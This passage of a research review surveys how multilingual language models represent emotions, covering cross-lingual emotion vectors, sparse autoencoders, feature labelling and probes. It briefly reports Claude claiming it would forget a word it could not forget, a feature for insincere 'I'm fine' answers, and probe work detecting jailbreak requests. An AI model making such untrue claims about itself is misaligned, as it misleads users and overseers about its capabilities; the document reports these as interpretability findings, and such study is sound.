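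The choice of labels also limits what the study can show. The 26 emotions come from earlier research in English, and each has exactly one Chinese label. "Disgust" is translated as *yànfán*, which is closer to being fed up than to revulsion at rotten food. "Awe" is *jìngzhòng*, or deep respect, and "entrapment" is *xiànjǐng*, a trap or snare. "Empathic pain" is *xīnténg*, a word for the ache of seeing someone you care about suffer that Chinese speakers also use about things they hate to see wasted. Some of the difference between the two spaces may therefore come from loose translation. Wu and colleagues mention emotions that are hard to translate, including German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, but none of these is among the 26.

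Their steering examples show how an emotion label can be wrong in another language. They asked Gemma questions in Chinese and steered it with vectors that they describe as coming from the English emotion space. In an answer steered towards sadness, an athlete who had just won at the last moment said they felt hollow, which fits the label. But in an answer steered towards "confusion", a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize described overwhelming loneliness, with nobody to understand their pain. One example proves little, but a test for general unpleasantness would miss this kind of error.

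### Agreement between averages

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, covered more languages. They used neutral sentences and versions of them expressing different emotions to find the main directions along which emotion varies in Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They then compared the average activation for each emotion with averages from eight collections of human writing. These included English tweets and Reddit comments, Hindi short stories, Italian YouTube and Facebook comments, French texts for children, and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

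Depending on the model, the average cosine between matching emotions ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 for English and from 0.83 to 0.94 for the other languages. Simple classifiers correctly identified the emotion of human-written texts 39 to 47 percent of the time in English and 40 to 45 percent in the other languages. English had no consistent advantage on either measure.

The classifiers did better than chance but were wrong more than half the time. Averages can match closely even when individual texts are misclassified, because averaging removes the ambiguous cases along with the noise. Languages tend to differ on those ambiguous cases, such as whether a particular bad feeling is closer to fear or to grief.

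Reichman and colleagues also found that distances between activations often changed from one collection to another. In the version of OLMo 2 with assistant training, about half the layers were severely distorted, for English and other languages alike. The researchers limit their claim of universality to the overall directions, not exact distances. The old German plays and the Hindi stories matched less well than the rest, which they attribute to the models having seen less text of either kind.

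Steering worked nearly as well in other languages as in English. In Llama, it raised the rate at which the model named the target emotion from 9 to 83 percent for English texts and from 8 to 84 percent for the others. In one French text, steering towards fear changed "I knew that I was taking risks" to "I fear that I was taking risks". But the researchers had trained the steering module to make the model choose the target emotion's label, so these rates show that steering can readily produce the labels in any of the languages, not that a French reader would divide up the emotions the same way.

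*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, August 2026) reports even closer agreement among vectors from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Cosine similarities between languages ranged from 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Each language has a single vector, which represents the task of labelling emotions rather than a particular emotion such as fear or joy. To make it, Xue and colleagues showed the model five sentences with their emotion labels, followed by a sentence without one. They recorded the average output of each of 20 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and added these averages together.

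In one of their tests, the model had to label a sentence from a list that mixed emotions with colours and nations. For "My heart dropped and I just replied 'No'", it answered "yellow". After they added the vector, it answered "fear". The vector evidently made the model answer with an emotion, while the model's own interpretation of the sentence determined which one.

Vectors from different languages were almost interchangeable in this test. The model's score on English sentences rose from 0.6 to 48.6 with the English vector, 46.3 with the Chinese one and 50.2 with the Spanish one. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false labels. Examples given in the prompt, without any added vector, were much less interchangeable. Qwen scored 66.6 on English sentences after seeing five English examples, but only 52.9 after Chinese examples and 51.8 after Russian ones. Differences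 between the datasets may explain part of the gap, since different people labelled each language. Even so, the instruction to label emotions carried over between languages better than the examples did.

The cosines are also hard to judge without a baseline. Jeong compared a model's activations for unrelated factual sentences with no emotional content and found an average cosine of 0.69 in a small Llama model, 0.85 in a small Qwen model and 0.99 in a small Gemma model. Xue and colleagues didn't subtract a common average from their vectors, so some of the similarity between languages may be present between any two vectors from the model. The vectors' success when swapped between languages is better evidence of a shared representation than the cosines are.

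### Where languages come apart

Earlier research on multilingual models emphasised differences. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) studied XLM-RoBERTa, an older model that produces embeddings for text in many languages. They machine-translated 271 English emotion words into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and put the words into short sentences such as "I feel joy". For each emotion, they correlated its distances to the other emotions in one language with the same distances in another. They did this once with a separate model for each language and once with XLM-RoBERTa for all of them.

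| Compared with English | Separate models | One multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

English also changed least between the monolingual and multilingual models. Distances in the English-only model correlated at 0.76 with the English distances in XLM-RoBERTa, while the correlations for the other three languages were between 0.32 and 0.38. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training pulls other languages' emotion words towards English.

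The separate models may not be a good standard, however. A correlation of 0.06 would mean that English and Japanese emotion words have almost nothing in common, which is hard to believe when human ratings of similarity in English and Korean correlate at 0.72. The four separate models had different training data, and their embeddings may have represented emotion poorly. If so, the multilingual model may have brought out real similarities. The results don't show whether it did this or imposed the structure of English on the other languages.

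Psychologists had already documented that pride is more acceptable in the United States than in Japan and that shame is less acceptable. Havaldar and colleagues also looked for this difference in the embeddings. As expected, English pride was slightly more pleasant than Japanese pride, and English shame was slightly less pleasant than Japanese shame. They had also predicted that English pride would be higher in arousal, but it wasn't, and they call the result inconclusive.

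One of their examples shows how translation can accidentally create a difference. They asked GPT-4 how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When told in English that it lived in Japan, GPT-4 said it would be nervous. When asked in Japanese, it said facing off against a friend would be fun. The annotator judged this culturally inappropriate, but the Japanese question used *taiketsu*, a word that can suggest a contest. GPT-4 may have understood the question and answered as if it were about a game.

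In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected new judgements in each country instead of using translated labels. They wrote 400 questions about situations, such as leaving a restaurant without tipping the waiter, and asked at least five people in each of six countries how they would feel. The majority answers from any two countries matched only 29 to 55 percent of the time, with Germany and India agreeing least. Some of that disagreement must be noise, since five people are a small sample.

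Language models didn't follow these differences well. Given an English prompt that named the country, GPT-4 matched the majority answer 64 percent of the time for Mexico but only 40 percent for India. A model that copied another country's answers would score between 29 and 55 percent, and GPT-4 scored within that range for India, Ethiopia, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. For all six countries, it answered "guilt" for failing to tip, though most people in Germany and the Emirates chose "neutral". Prompting in the local language made little difference for Mexico and India, and it lowered GPT-4's score for Ethiopia from 54 to 29 percent.

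These tests measure a model's output, so they don't show whether its internal concepts follow English. A model could represent several cultures' emotions well and still fail to predict how Ethiopians feel about tipping. The tests also limited answers to "joy", "fear", "sadness", "anger", "guilt" or "neutral", with shame counted under guilt. This removes the boundary between guilt and shame, which English and Korean speakers draw differently. Belay and colleagues cite work noting that Tahitian has no direct word for sadness and Amharic has no exact word for surprise.

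### Other languages inside English vectors

When Jeong steered small Qwen models with emotion vectors built from English, Chinese words began to appear in the English output. Steering towards "desperate" produced *zhǎo le* ("searched"), "hostile" produced *rùqīn* ("invade"), and "happy" produced *zhōngyú yínglái le* (roughly "has finally arrived"). None of these is a translation of the English emotion word, and *juéwàng*, the usual Chinese for "desperate", didn't appear. Jeong suggests that the vectors represent what an emotion is like in practice, which a person might express by searching or attacking.

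That would mean an English-derived vector activates associations its English name doesn't convey. But the Chinese words appeared only at fairly strong steering, and at the highest strength the Qwen models' text became 12 to 24 times less predictable to an independent language model. Qwen's training data includes a great deal of Chinese, so it may switch to common Chinese words as its English breaks down. It is also easy to see a link between "searched" and desperation after the fact. Jeong treats the finding as preliminary because it comes from one family of models and a few emotions.

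Hollowell found something similar without steering, by projecting Gemma 2 27B's English-derived vectors onto the model's output vocabulary. The top five tokens for "loving" included "tenderness" and *corações*, Portuguese for "hearts", along with "goofy" and a rare Chinese character. Those for "desperate" included "desperation" and the fragment *desesper*, which begins the word for despair in several Romance languages, but also *yasashii*, Japanese for "kind" or "gentle". The same projection in Claude gave a cleaner list with more English.

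*Corações* ("hearts") fits the idea that Gemma shares a concept of love between English and Portuguese. The stray tokens are a reason for caution, because almost any direction will match some foreign words in a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Hollowell also points out that the vectors are linked to words in many languages but were built and tested using only English material.

### Why agreement isn't universality

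These results make it unlikely that multilingual models represent emotions entirely separately in each language. The evidence for shared representations is good for valence and reasonable for a few common emotions such as joy, fear and anger. The results were not guaranteed, since a model could have used different features for Chinese and English words.

Finding the same emotions in several languages doesn't show that those emotions are universal. Wu and colleagues started with English categories, and Havaldar and colleagues with English words. Xue and colleagues used the six emotions that Ekman considered basic. Such comparisons include only emotions with a recognisable equivalent in every language compared, so they favour the emotions on which languages agree. Adding more languages wouldn't help if researchers looked for the same six emotions in each.

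Suppose one model has learned only the emotions that English names, and classifies all emotions in Japanese text as one of those. A second model has also learned *amae*, the wish to be indulged by someone close, from its Japanese training data. Both would represent "fear" in much the same way in English and Japanese, and both would do equally well in every experiment described so far. Telling them apart would require testing for *amae*.

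Omitting Japanese emotion concepts such as *amae* could matter more if a model uses the same concepts in every language. *Amae* might then be active but unmeasured in a conversation entirely in English. If the model used its Japanese concepts only for Japanese text, a researcher who studied only English conversations could safely ignore them.

*Amae* might be a mixture of "dependent", "safe" and "loving", in which case the vectors for those words would capture nearly all of it. Researchers could test this with existing methods.

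### A test with *amae*

The test would need a model that reads Japanese well and whose activations anyone can inspect, such as a recent Gemma. Japanese writers would write several hundred short stories about *amae* without using the word, and other native speakers would check them. The writers would also produce matching sets, on the same range of topics, about emotions whose names translate into English, such as jealousy, pride and fear.

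Researchers would then build the *amae* vector as they build the English ones, except that they would subtract the average over all the Japanese stories. Subtracting an English average would leave a vector that mostly represented Japanese text. The quantity of interest is the share of the vector that lies within the span of the English vectors:

share = ‖*Pv*‖² / ‖*v*‖²

Here *v* is the *amae* vector, *Pv* is the part of it that the English vectors can reproduce, and the double bars stand for length. A share of 1 means the English vectors reproduce the *amae* vector completely. The chance level in Gemma 2 27B is about 0.04.

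The share of the *amae* vector that English emotion words capture means little without held-out English words for comparison. Researchers could remove "jealous" and close synonyms such as "envious" from the English list, then measure how much the remaining words capture of two "jealous" vectors, one from English stories and one from the Japanese stories about jealousy. Suppose the shares were 0.80 for the English vector, 0.65 for the Japanese one and 0.40 for *amae*. The drop from 0.80 to 0.65 would reflect the change of language, and the further drop to 0.40 would be evidence that the English list misses something about *amae* in particular. If *amae* also scored 0.65, leaving it off the list would lose no more than leaving off an ordinary English word. The comparison should use dozens of held-out words, because some English emotions are easier to reconstruct than others.

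A vector from a small set of stories contains random noise, most of which will fall outside the span and lower the measured share. If the true share were 0.80 but noise made up 30 percent of the vector's squared length, the measured share would be about 0.57. Each vector should therefore come from the same number of stories, and researchers could estimate the noise by splitting each set in half and comparing the vectors from the two halves.

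Stories about *amae* may contain more mothers and small children than stories about jealousy, so a low share could arise because the part outside the span represents those characters and not the emotion. Comparing each story with a version that keeps the same people and events but removes the wish to be indulged would help to rule this out. Researchers could also check whether the part outside the span identifies *amae* in new stories about colleagues or friends, and whether steering with it makes a character more likely to presume on others' kindness.

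The test is worth repeating with English stories that describe *amae* without naming it. If these gave nearly the same vector as the Japanese stories, the model would have the concept in English too, and a longer English list with a few descriptive phrases could capture it. If the vector was different, researchers would need stories written in the language that has the word.

The same design would work for Spanish *grima* and Persian *ænduh*, but would hardly work for *fago*, because there are few texts in the language of Ifaluk for a model to learn from. No published study appears to have run this test or built vectors for culture-specific emotions from stories in the languages that name them.

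## How sparse autoencoders find features without a word list, and where English returns

Researchers could run the proposed test for *amae* only because they already know the word and can ask for stories about it. They can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), however, without a list of emotions. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time, and researchers don't specify what the directions should stand for. But they still choose the training text and the size of the dictionary, and they later pick out the emotion features and name them. English can affect the result at each of these steps.

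### How an SAE breaks up an activation

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. For each token, the SAE starts with the activation *x*. Its first part, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of weights belonging to feature *i*, and *b*ᵢ is an offset. Negative results become zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. The full list of strengths is the sparse code. The second part, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction *d*ᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a constant *c*:

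*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over a large body of text:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild an activation from thousands of features at once, and few of them would mean much on their own.

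Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the dictionary held the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The SAE could rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. If activations like (3, 4) are common, training therefore favours a dictionary with a separate direction for them.

Nothing in the loss refers to words or emotions. A feature is one unit of the dictionary. Its encoder weights determine when it is active, and when active it adds its own direction to the rebuilt activation. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The dictionaries included features for sadness, for errors in computer code and for the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge feature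 was also active on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained no images.

Training SAEs takes a lot of computing power, so most researchers use ones released by others. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides more than 400 for Google's Gemma 2 models. The loss used to train these SAEs penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. In the example above, the penalty would be 2λ for the pair of directions and λ for the single one.

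### Common concepts come first

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it occurs in the training text. Suppose a feature would lower the loss by 1 on every token where its concept is present and change nothing elsewhere. If the concept is present in one token per ten thousand, the feature lowers the average loss by 0.0001 per token. If it is present in one per ten million, the reduction is 0.0000001. The rarer concept's feature would have to lower the loss a thousand times as much at each appearance to be equally worth including in the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues trained their smallest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, in which the common concept would appear about 400,000 times and the rare one about 400 times.

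Templeton and colleagues measured this effect by looking for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They found that in a dictionary with *N* working features, meaning features that ever become active, a concept is more likely than not to have its own feature if it appears at least once in roughly every *N* tokens. A dictionary with 16,384 working features would probably have a feature for a concept that appears once in about 16,000 tokens, while a concept that appears once in ten million tokens would need about ten million working features. They derived this rule from concepts with unambiguous one-word names in a single model, so it is only a rough guide to emotions in Gemma.

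These frequencies depend on the mix of languages in the training text. Suppose *amae* is present in one of every 100,000 Japanese tokens. If Japanese makes up 1 percent of the training text, *amae* is present in one of every 10 million training tokens. If the text is divided equally among Japanese and 20 other languages, the figure rises to one in 2.1 million.

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used text from the same distribution as the training text of the first Gemma models, which *Gemma* (2024) describes as "primarily-English data from web documents, mathematics, and code". *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates the mix at 45.7 percent English and 28.4 percent other languages, based on Gemma's tokenizer, whose vocabulary reflects which strings of characters were common in the text used to build it. The rest is presumably mostly code, so English would make up about 62 percent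 of the ordinary prose. But Gemma's tokenizer comes from Google's Gemini models, so the estimate may describe Gemini's text better than Gemma's.

The models that Gemma Scope analyses were also trained mostly on English text, according to *Gemma 2* (2024). A concept such as *amae* could therefore be weak in the model before anybody trains an SAE on it. But an SAE can also lose distinctions that the model makes. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports that Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, separates languages less clearly than the model's own activations do. The researchers suspect that the English-heavy training text and the design of the SAEs both contribute.

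To isolate the effect of the text, the researchers trained two matching sets of SAEs, one on English Wikipedia and one on equal amounts of Wikipedia in 21 languages. They then used the features to switch the language a model was writing in. In Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual SAEs did better on every measure of language control and text quality, while in Llama the gains were smaller. This is good evidence that the training text matters, but the evidence covers only features that distinguish languages. The training runs were also short, using about 123 million tokens, or fewer than 6 million per language in the multilingual set. An emotion present in one of every 100,000 Japanese tokens would have appeared fewer than sixty times.

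A dictionary trained on English-heavy text still contains some features for other languages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) identified 540 features specific to a single language in Llama 3.2 1B, and found such features in Gemma Scope too. But they searched only for features active on more than 10 percent of tokens in at least one language. Features that common probably track spelling and grammar, so their survival is weak evidence that a feature for a rare emotion would survive too.

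The text used to train an SAE also affects whether it can find states peculiar to AI systems. Templeton and colleagues included no conversations between users and an assistant in their SAE training data, and almost all of Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on the kind of text used for pretraining. Few web pages describe an assistant using up its token budget, the situation in which Anthropic saw the "desperate" vector activate. If a model has a distinct state for that situation, SAEs trained on web pages have had few examples from which to learn a feature for it.

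### How many emotions a dictionary contains

The smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has one feature covering San Francisco, the next has two, and the largest has eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. The narrower features point in similar directions to the original, but each responds to something more specific.

Emotions could split in the same way. Suppose that sadness is present in one token per 5,000, grief in one per 20,000, loneliness in one per 50,000 and homesickness in one per 400,000. Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries of several sizes for the same layer of the same model. If every feature in them worked, the rough rule would predict this for three of the sizes:

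| Features in the dictionary | Rarest concept likely to have its own feature | Kinds of sadness found |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 in 16,384 tokens | sadness |
| 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 tokens | sadness, grief, loneliness |
| 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 tokens | sadness, grief, loneliness, homesickness |

A researcher would count one, three or four emotions in the same model. The real outcome could be less tidy, because narrower features may replace the broad one instead of appearing alongside it. If the text is mostly English, the kinds of sadness that English speakers often write about would tend to become separate features first.

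Larger dictionaries divide the features found in smaller ones and also add new ones. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in their two larger dictionaries that had no apparent counterpart in the smallest. Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them.

To count emotions, researchers also have to decide where emotion ends, because the autoencoder's dictionary doesn't separate emotional features from the others. Near a feature for inner conflict, for example, Templeton and colleagues found features for guilt, reluctance and emotional struggle, and further away, features for legal conflict and balancing trade-offs.

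### Picking out the emotion features

Researchers usually draw that line using emotion words or labelled texts. The comparison of English and Chinese features began with 26 emotion labels and the words people associate with them. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) instead used 9,870 texts with emotion labels from the people whose experiences they describe. It examined why language models recognise some emotions better than others, and kept only anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. Four of its seven models were Gemma 3 models with SAEs from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

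Shu and colleagues asked a model which emotion each text implied, and ran the final token's activation at every layer through an SAE. They discarded features that were active on fewer than 1 percent of the texts. For each emotion, they then kept the 10 percent of features with the highest average activation on texts with that label.

Next, they switched off one feature at a time and measured how the model's score for each of the six emotion words changed. They discarded features that affected all six about equally. Finally, they switched off the strongest remaining features together, to find the smallest group that had nearly the full effect. This left an average of 251 features per model.

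Those features affect the models' answers. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off the earliest ones changed fewer than 20 percent of the answers that had been correct, while switching off the ones in the last layers changed up to about 80 percent. Shu and colleagues also learned a multiplier for each feature, without changing the models' own weights. Across the seven models, this raised the average score for recognising emotions from 0.60 to 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Disgust improved most, from 0.42 to 0.68.

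Fear depended on a few features with strong effects, whereas disgust depended on many weak ones. Disgust and anger shared more features than any other pair of emotions, but on average only 12 percent of the features selected for either emotion appeared in both sets. When the researchers copied the activity of disgust features into the models as they processed texts about other emotions, the models often switched their answer to "anger" instead of "disgust".

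Shu and colleagues conclude that the models represent disgust weakly and that anger often overshadows it. But the English category could produce a similar pattern. In some of the models, texts labelled "disgust" fell into separate clusters for physical contamination and for breaches of social norms. If a model represented these as two clear states, and the second resembled anger, a search for a single "disgust" would still find scattered features that overlapped with anger. Each text had only one of six labels, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. They acknowledge that some texts labelled "disgust" may also express anger. They didn't try much larger feature dictionaries, which might have separated the two kinds of disgust.

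This procedure could also discard an emotion that the SAE had found. Suppose that a dictionary contained an *amae* feature. It would need to be active on at least 99 of the 9,870 texts to pass the first filter. Suppose it passed, and switching it off affected the scores for "joy", "sadness" and "fear" in the proportions 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Shu and colleagues measure how widely a feature's effects are spread using normalised entropy:

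*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln 6

Here *p* is the share of the feature's total effect that falls on each emotion. *H* is 0 when a feature affects only one of the six emotions and 1 when it affects all six equally. The *amae* feature would score 0.61. A feature with 90 percent of its effect on "joy" and 2 percent on each of the others would score 0.27. The procedure favours low scores, so it would be more likely to keep the joy feature and discard the *amae* feature as too general, even though the *amae* feature might be just as specific to an emotion that wasn't among the six.

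### Naming the features

An SAE identifies its features only by number. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how researchers usually name these features. They show a language model some texts that strongly activate a feature and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. To check the answer, they ask a language model to judge whether other texts fit the description, then compare its judgements with the feature's actual activity. The descriptions are usually in English, whatever the language of the texts.

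Andrylie and colleagues report median accuracies of 75 and 76 percent for their language-specific features in two versions of this test, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Precision averaged 0.85 and recall 0.64. At those averages, if a feature was active in 100 of 200 texts, the labelling model would find 64 of the 100 and wrongly add about 11 others. Labels for emotion features could be better or worse.

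Another problem is that the labels for two of this study's English features don't mention that the features respond specifically to English. One label describes conversational fragments, filler words and idioms, and the other describes dates, punctuation and proper nouns in formal writing. A model that labels emotion features might likewise leave out whatever English speakers take for granted.

Labels based on the strongest examples may also be too narrow. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate how well texts matched the descriptions of four easily interpreted features. The match was good for texts that strongly activated a feature, but worse for those that activated it weakly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks. Suppose a feature's strongest examples were about grief and its weaker ones about regret. A labelling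 model that was shown only the strongest would label it "grief", although Persian *ænduh* would describe the whole range better.

Even a high score for a label has limited value. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores do not distinguish trained models from models with random weights, so a label can apparently fit the texts without describing anything the model learned.

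Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, propose describing features from a model's weights, without example texts or a labelling model. They compare a feature's encoder weights with the vector for every token in the model's vocabulary to see which words would activate the feature. They then project its decoder direction onto the output vocabulary, much as Hollowell did with emotion vectors, to see which words the feature makes more likely. They also test how the direction would affect attention in the next layer.

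Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. About 24 percent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B met these criteria. Those percentages depend on the cut-offs, which they set at the median for one layer of each model. Their causal test is more convincing. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they switched off semantic features and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. In 88 to 100 percent of comparisons, the change was larger than when they switched off a similar feature that had not counted as semantic.

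This approach doesn't need an English-speaking labeller, and the resulting token lists can include several languages. One feature in Gemma promotes "your" and its equivalents in Thai, Korean and Lithuanian. But the spelling test favours words that look alike, so a feature that promoted "joy", Russian *radost'* and Japanese *yorokobi* would be at a disadvantage. Token lists can also be ambiguous. The top tokens for another Gemma feature include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", so it could concern either trust or the lack of it. An emotion feature that worked mainly by directing attention to threats in a text might have no clear token list.

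### Features nobody asked for

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude questions such as "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?", then removed the features that were also active when they asked about the weather. One of the remaining features responds when someone says "I'm fine" or gives another positive but insincere answer. None of the 171 emotion words describes this kind of answer. Sofroniew and colleagues found related "emotion deflection" vectors, but only after they had dialogues written about people who hide their feelings. The SAE had learned the "I'm fine" feature before anyone looked for it.

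People often answer "How are you?" insincerely, so the feature may only reflect what Claude predicts will come next. It doesn't show that Claude itself was being insincere. Templeton and colleagues warn that Claude might similarly use emotion features when telling a user that it has no emotions.

In another test, researchers gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and had it complete "John feels". The two features that contributed most to the answer "sad" were one for sadness and one for wanting to be alone. English has no common emotion word for wanting to be alone, and "lonely" means nearly the opposite. Researchers working from a list of emotion words would probably have found the first feature but not the second.

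In the most surprising example, researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it would, though it had no way to. Just before that reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set the feature to twice its normal maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget it. They write that they might not have predicted the feature's involvement. Peng and colleagues consider the main strength of SAEs to be finding concepts that nobody specified in advance, even if simpler methods are better at detecting a concept that has already been chosen.

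SAEs may miss some states, however. Those that Templeton and colleagues trained accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in Claude's activations, so the reconstructions lacked up to 35 percent. The researchers think they may be orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied.

A model can also represent a concept without having a separate feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Features for compassion, love and sadness might represent *fago* in the same way. So failing to find an *amae* feature in Gemma Scope would be weak evidence that Gemma doesn't represent *amae*. Finding a feature that was active both when a Japanese child clings to a busy parent and when an American asks a friend for an unreasonable favour would be much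 stronger evidence that it does.

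## Labelled probes compared with unsupervised discovery

Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are. In 2025 several teams compared them with ordinary probes, which are trained on labelled examples, and the probes nearly always did better. Defenders of SAEs reply that each test used a concept chosen in advance. That reply matters for emotion because the choice of concepts is itself in doubt.

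### Detecting a concept somebody has chosen

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The three emotion tasks are deciding whether a tweet expresses worry, happiness or sadness. For each task, they ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation at the final token. Ordinary probes used the whole activation, while sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes used only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

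The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods would help someone who keeps whichever method does best on held-out data. With up to 1,024 training examples, that person would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score on new examples would have fallen slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able to fit accidental patterns in the data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes brought no average improvement under any of these conditions. Members of the team write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that early gains for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong enough ordinary method. For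 example, SAE probes that used a whole text instead of its last token beat ordinary probes 19.6 percent of the time, but only 8.7 percent once the ordinary probes could use the whole text too.

They also tested eight tasks in which the new texts differed in kind from the training texts, and ordinary probes again tended to do better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with English training texts and French test texts. The best single feature, automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. It wasn't active on the French phrase. A feature labelled "grief" could depend on English in the same way, and a researcher who tested it only in English wouldn't notice.

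Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similar results in 2025 and gave SAE research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar material. Single SAE features did much worse, and groups of about twenty fitted the training data but did less well on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar material than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

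The team wouldn't have changed direction because of this experiment alone, but other teams had also reported failures, and clear successes were rare given how much work had gone into SAEs. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. Two of its members, Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, also co-wrote Gemma Scope 2.

Smith and colleagues offer two explanations but couldn't tell which was right. The SAE may have failed to learn a concept the model has. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE worked properly and the probe combined many separate concepts into one useful direction. Researchers who found an excellent "disgusted" probe but no disgust feature would face the same uncertainty.

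### Finding a concept nobody has chosen

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at discovery, based on studies that looked for concepts without specifying them in advance. One team trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked out the features that predicted readers' engagement, and had a language model describe them. More of the resulting hypotheses were statistically significant than those from other methods, and people rated them as more helpful. The same approach found concepts that predict partisanship in speeches to Congress.

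Unsupervised methods have also found features inside language models that few people would have thought to build probes for. In one example, a model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the second line began, so the model had apparently planned its rhyme. When another prompt asked for 36 + 59, one active feature represented adding a number near 40 to a number near 50, and another represented an answer ending in 5.

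Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that a researcher can't say beforehand which concept will answer the question. The concept itself may be familiar, as it would be if surprise turned out to predict clicks. SAEs could therefore help with part of the omission problem by finding states that a researcher knows but forgot to list, such as being attentive. The examples are weaker evidence that SAEs can reveal states with no English name, because Peng and colleagues define a concept by its description in ordinary language, and every concept in their examples has a short English description. Somebody still has to describe the features an SAE finds, just as somebody has to describe the piles when people sort faces freely.

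They also point out that a bad suggestion is easy to catch, because once someone proposes that a certain kind of headline attracts readers, researchers can label headlines directly, without the SAE. This is a good argument for headlines, but a suggestion about a model's internal state is harder to check, because nobody can tell from a text what state the model was in.

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) describes a compromise between labelled probes and unsupervised discovery. The experimenters used texts about eight emotions to search an SAE's 16,384 features, and kept 310 that were strongly active on emotional texts and barely active on neutral ones. They say the texts pick up far more than the eight categories. This is plausible, since a story about betrayal may also contain loneliness or relief. But the search would miss a feeling that none of the texts contained. Because it excludes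 features that are active on neutral texts, it could also discard a state that accompanies routine work, as could the neutral-dialogue step for emotion vectors.

### Controls for probes and for SAEs

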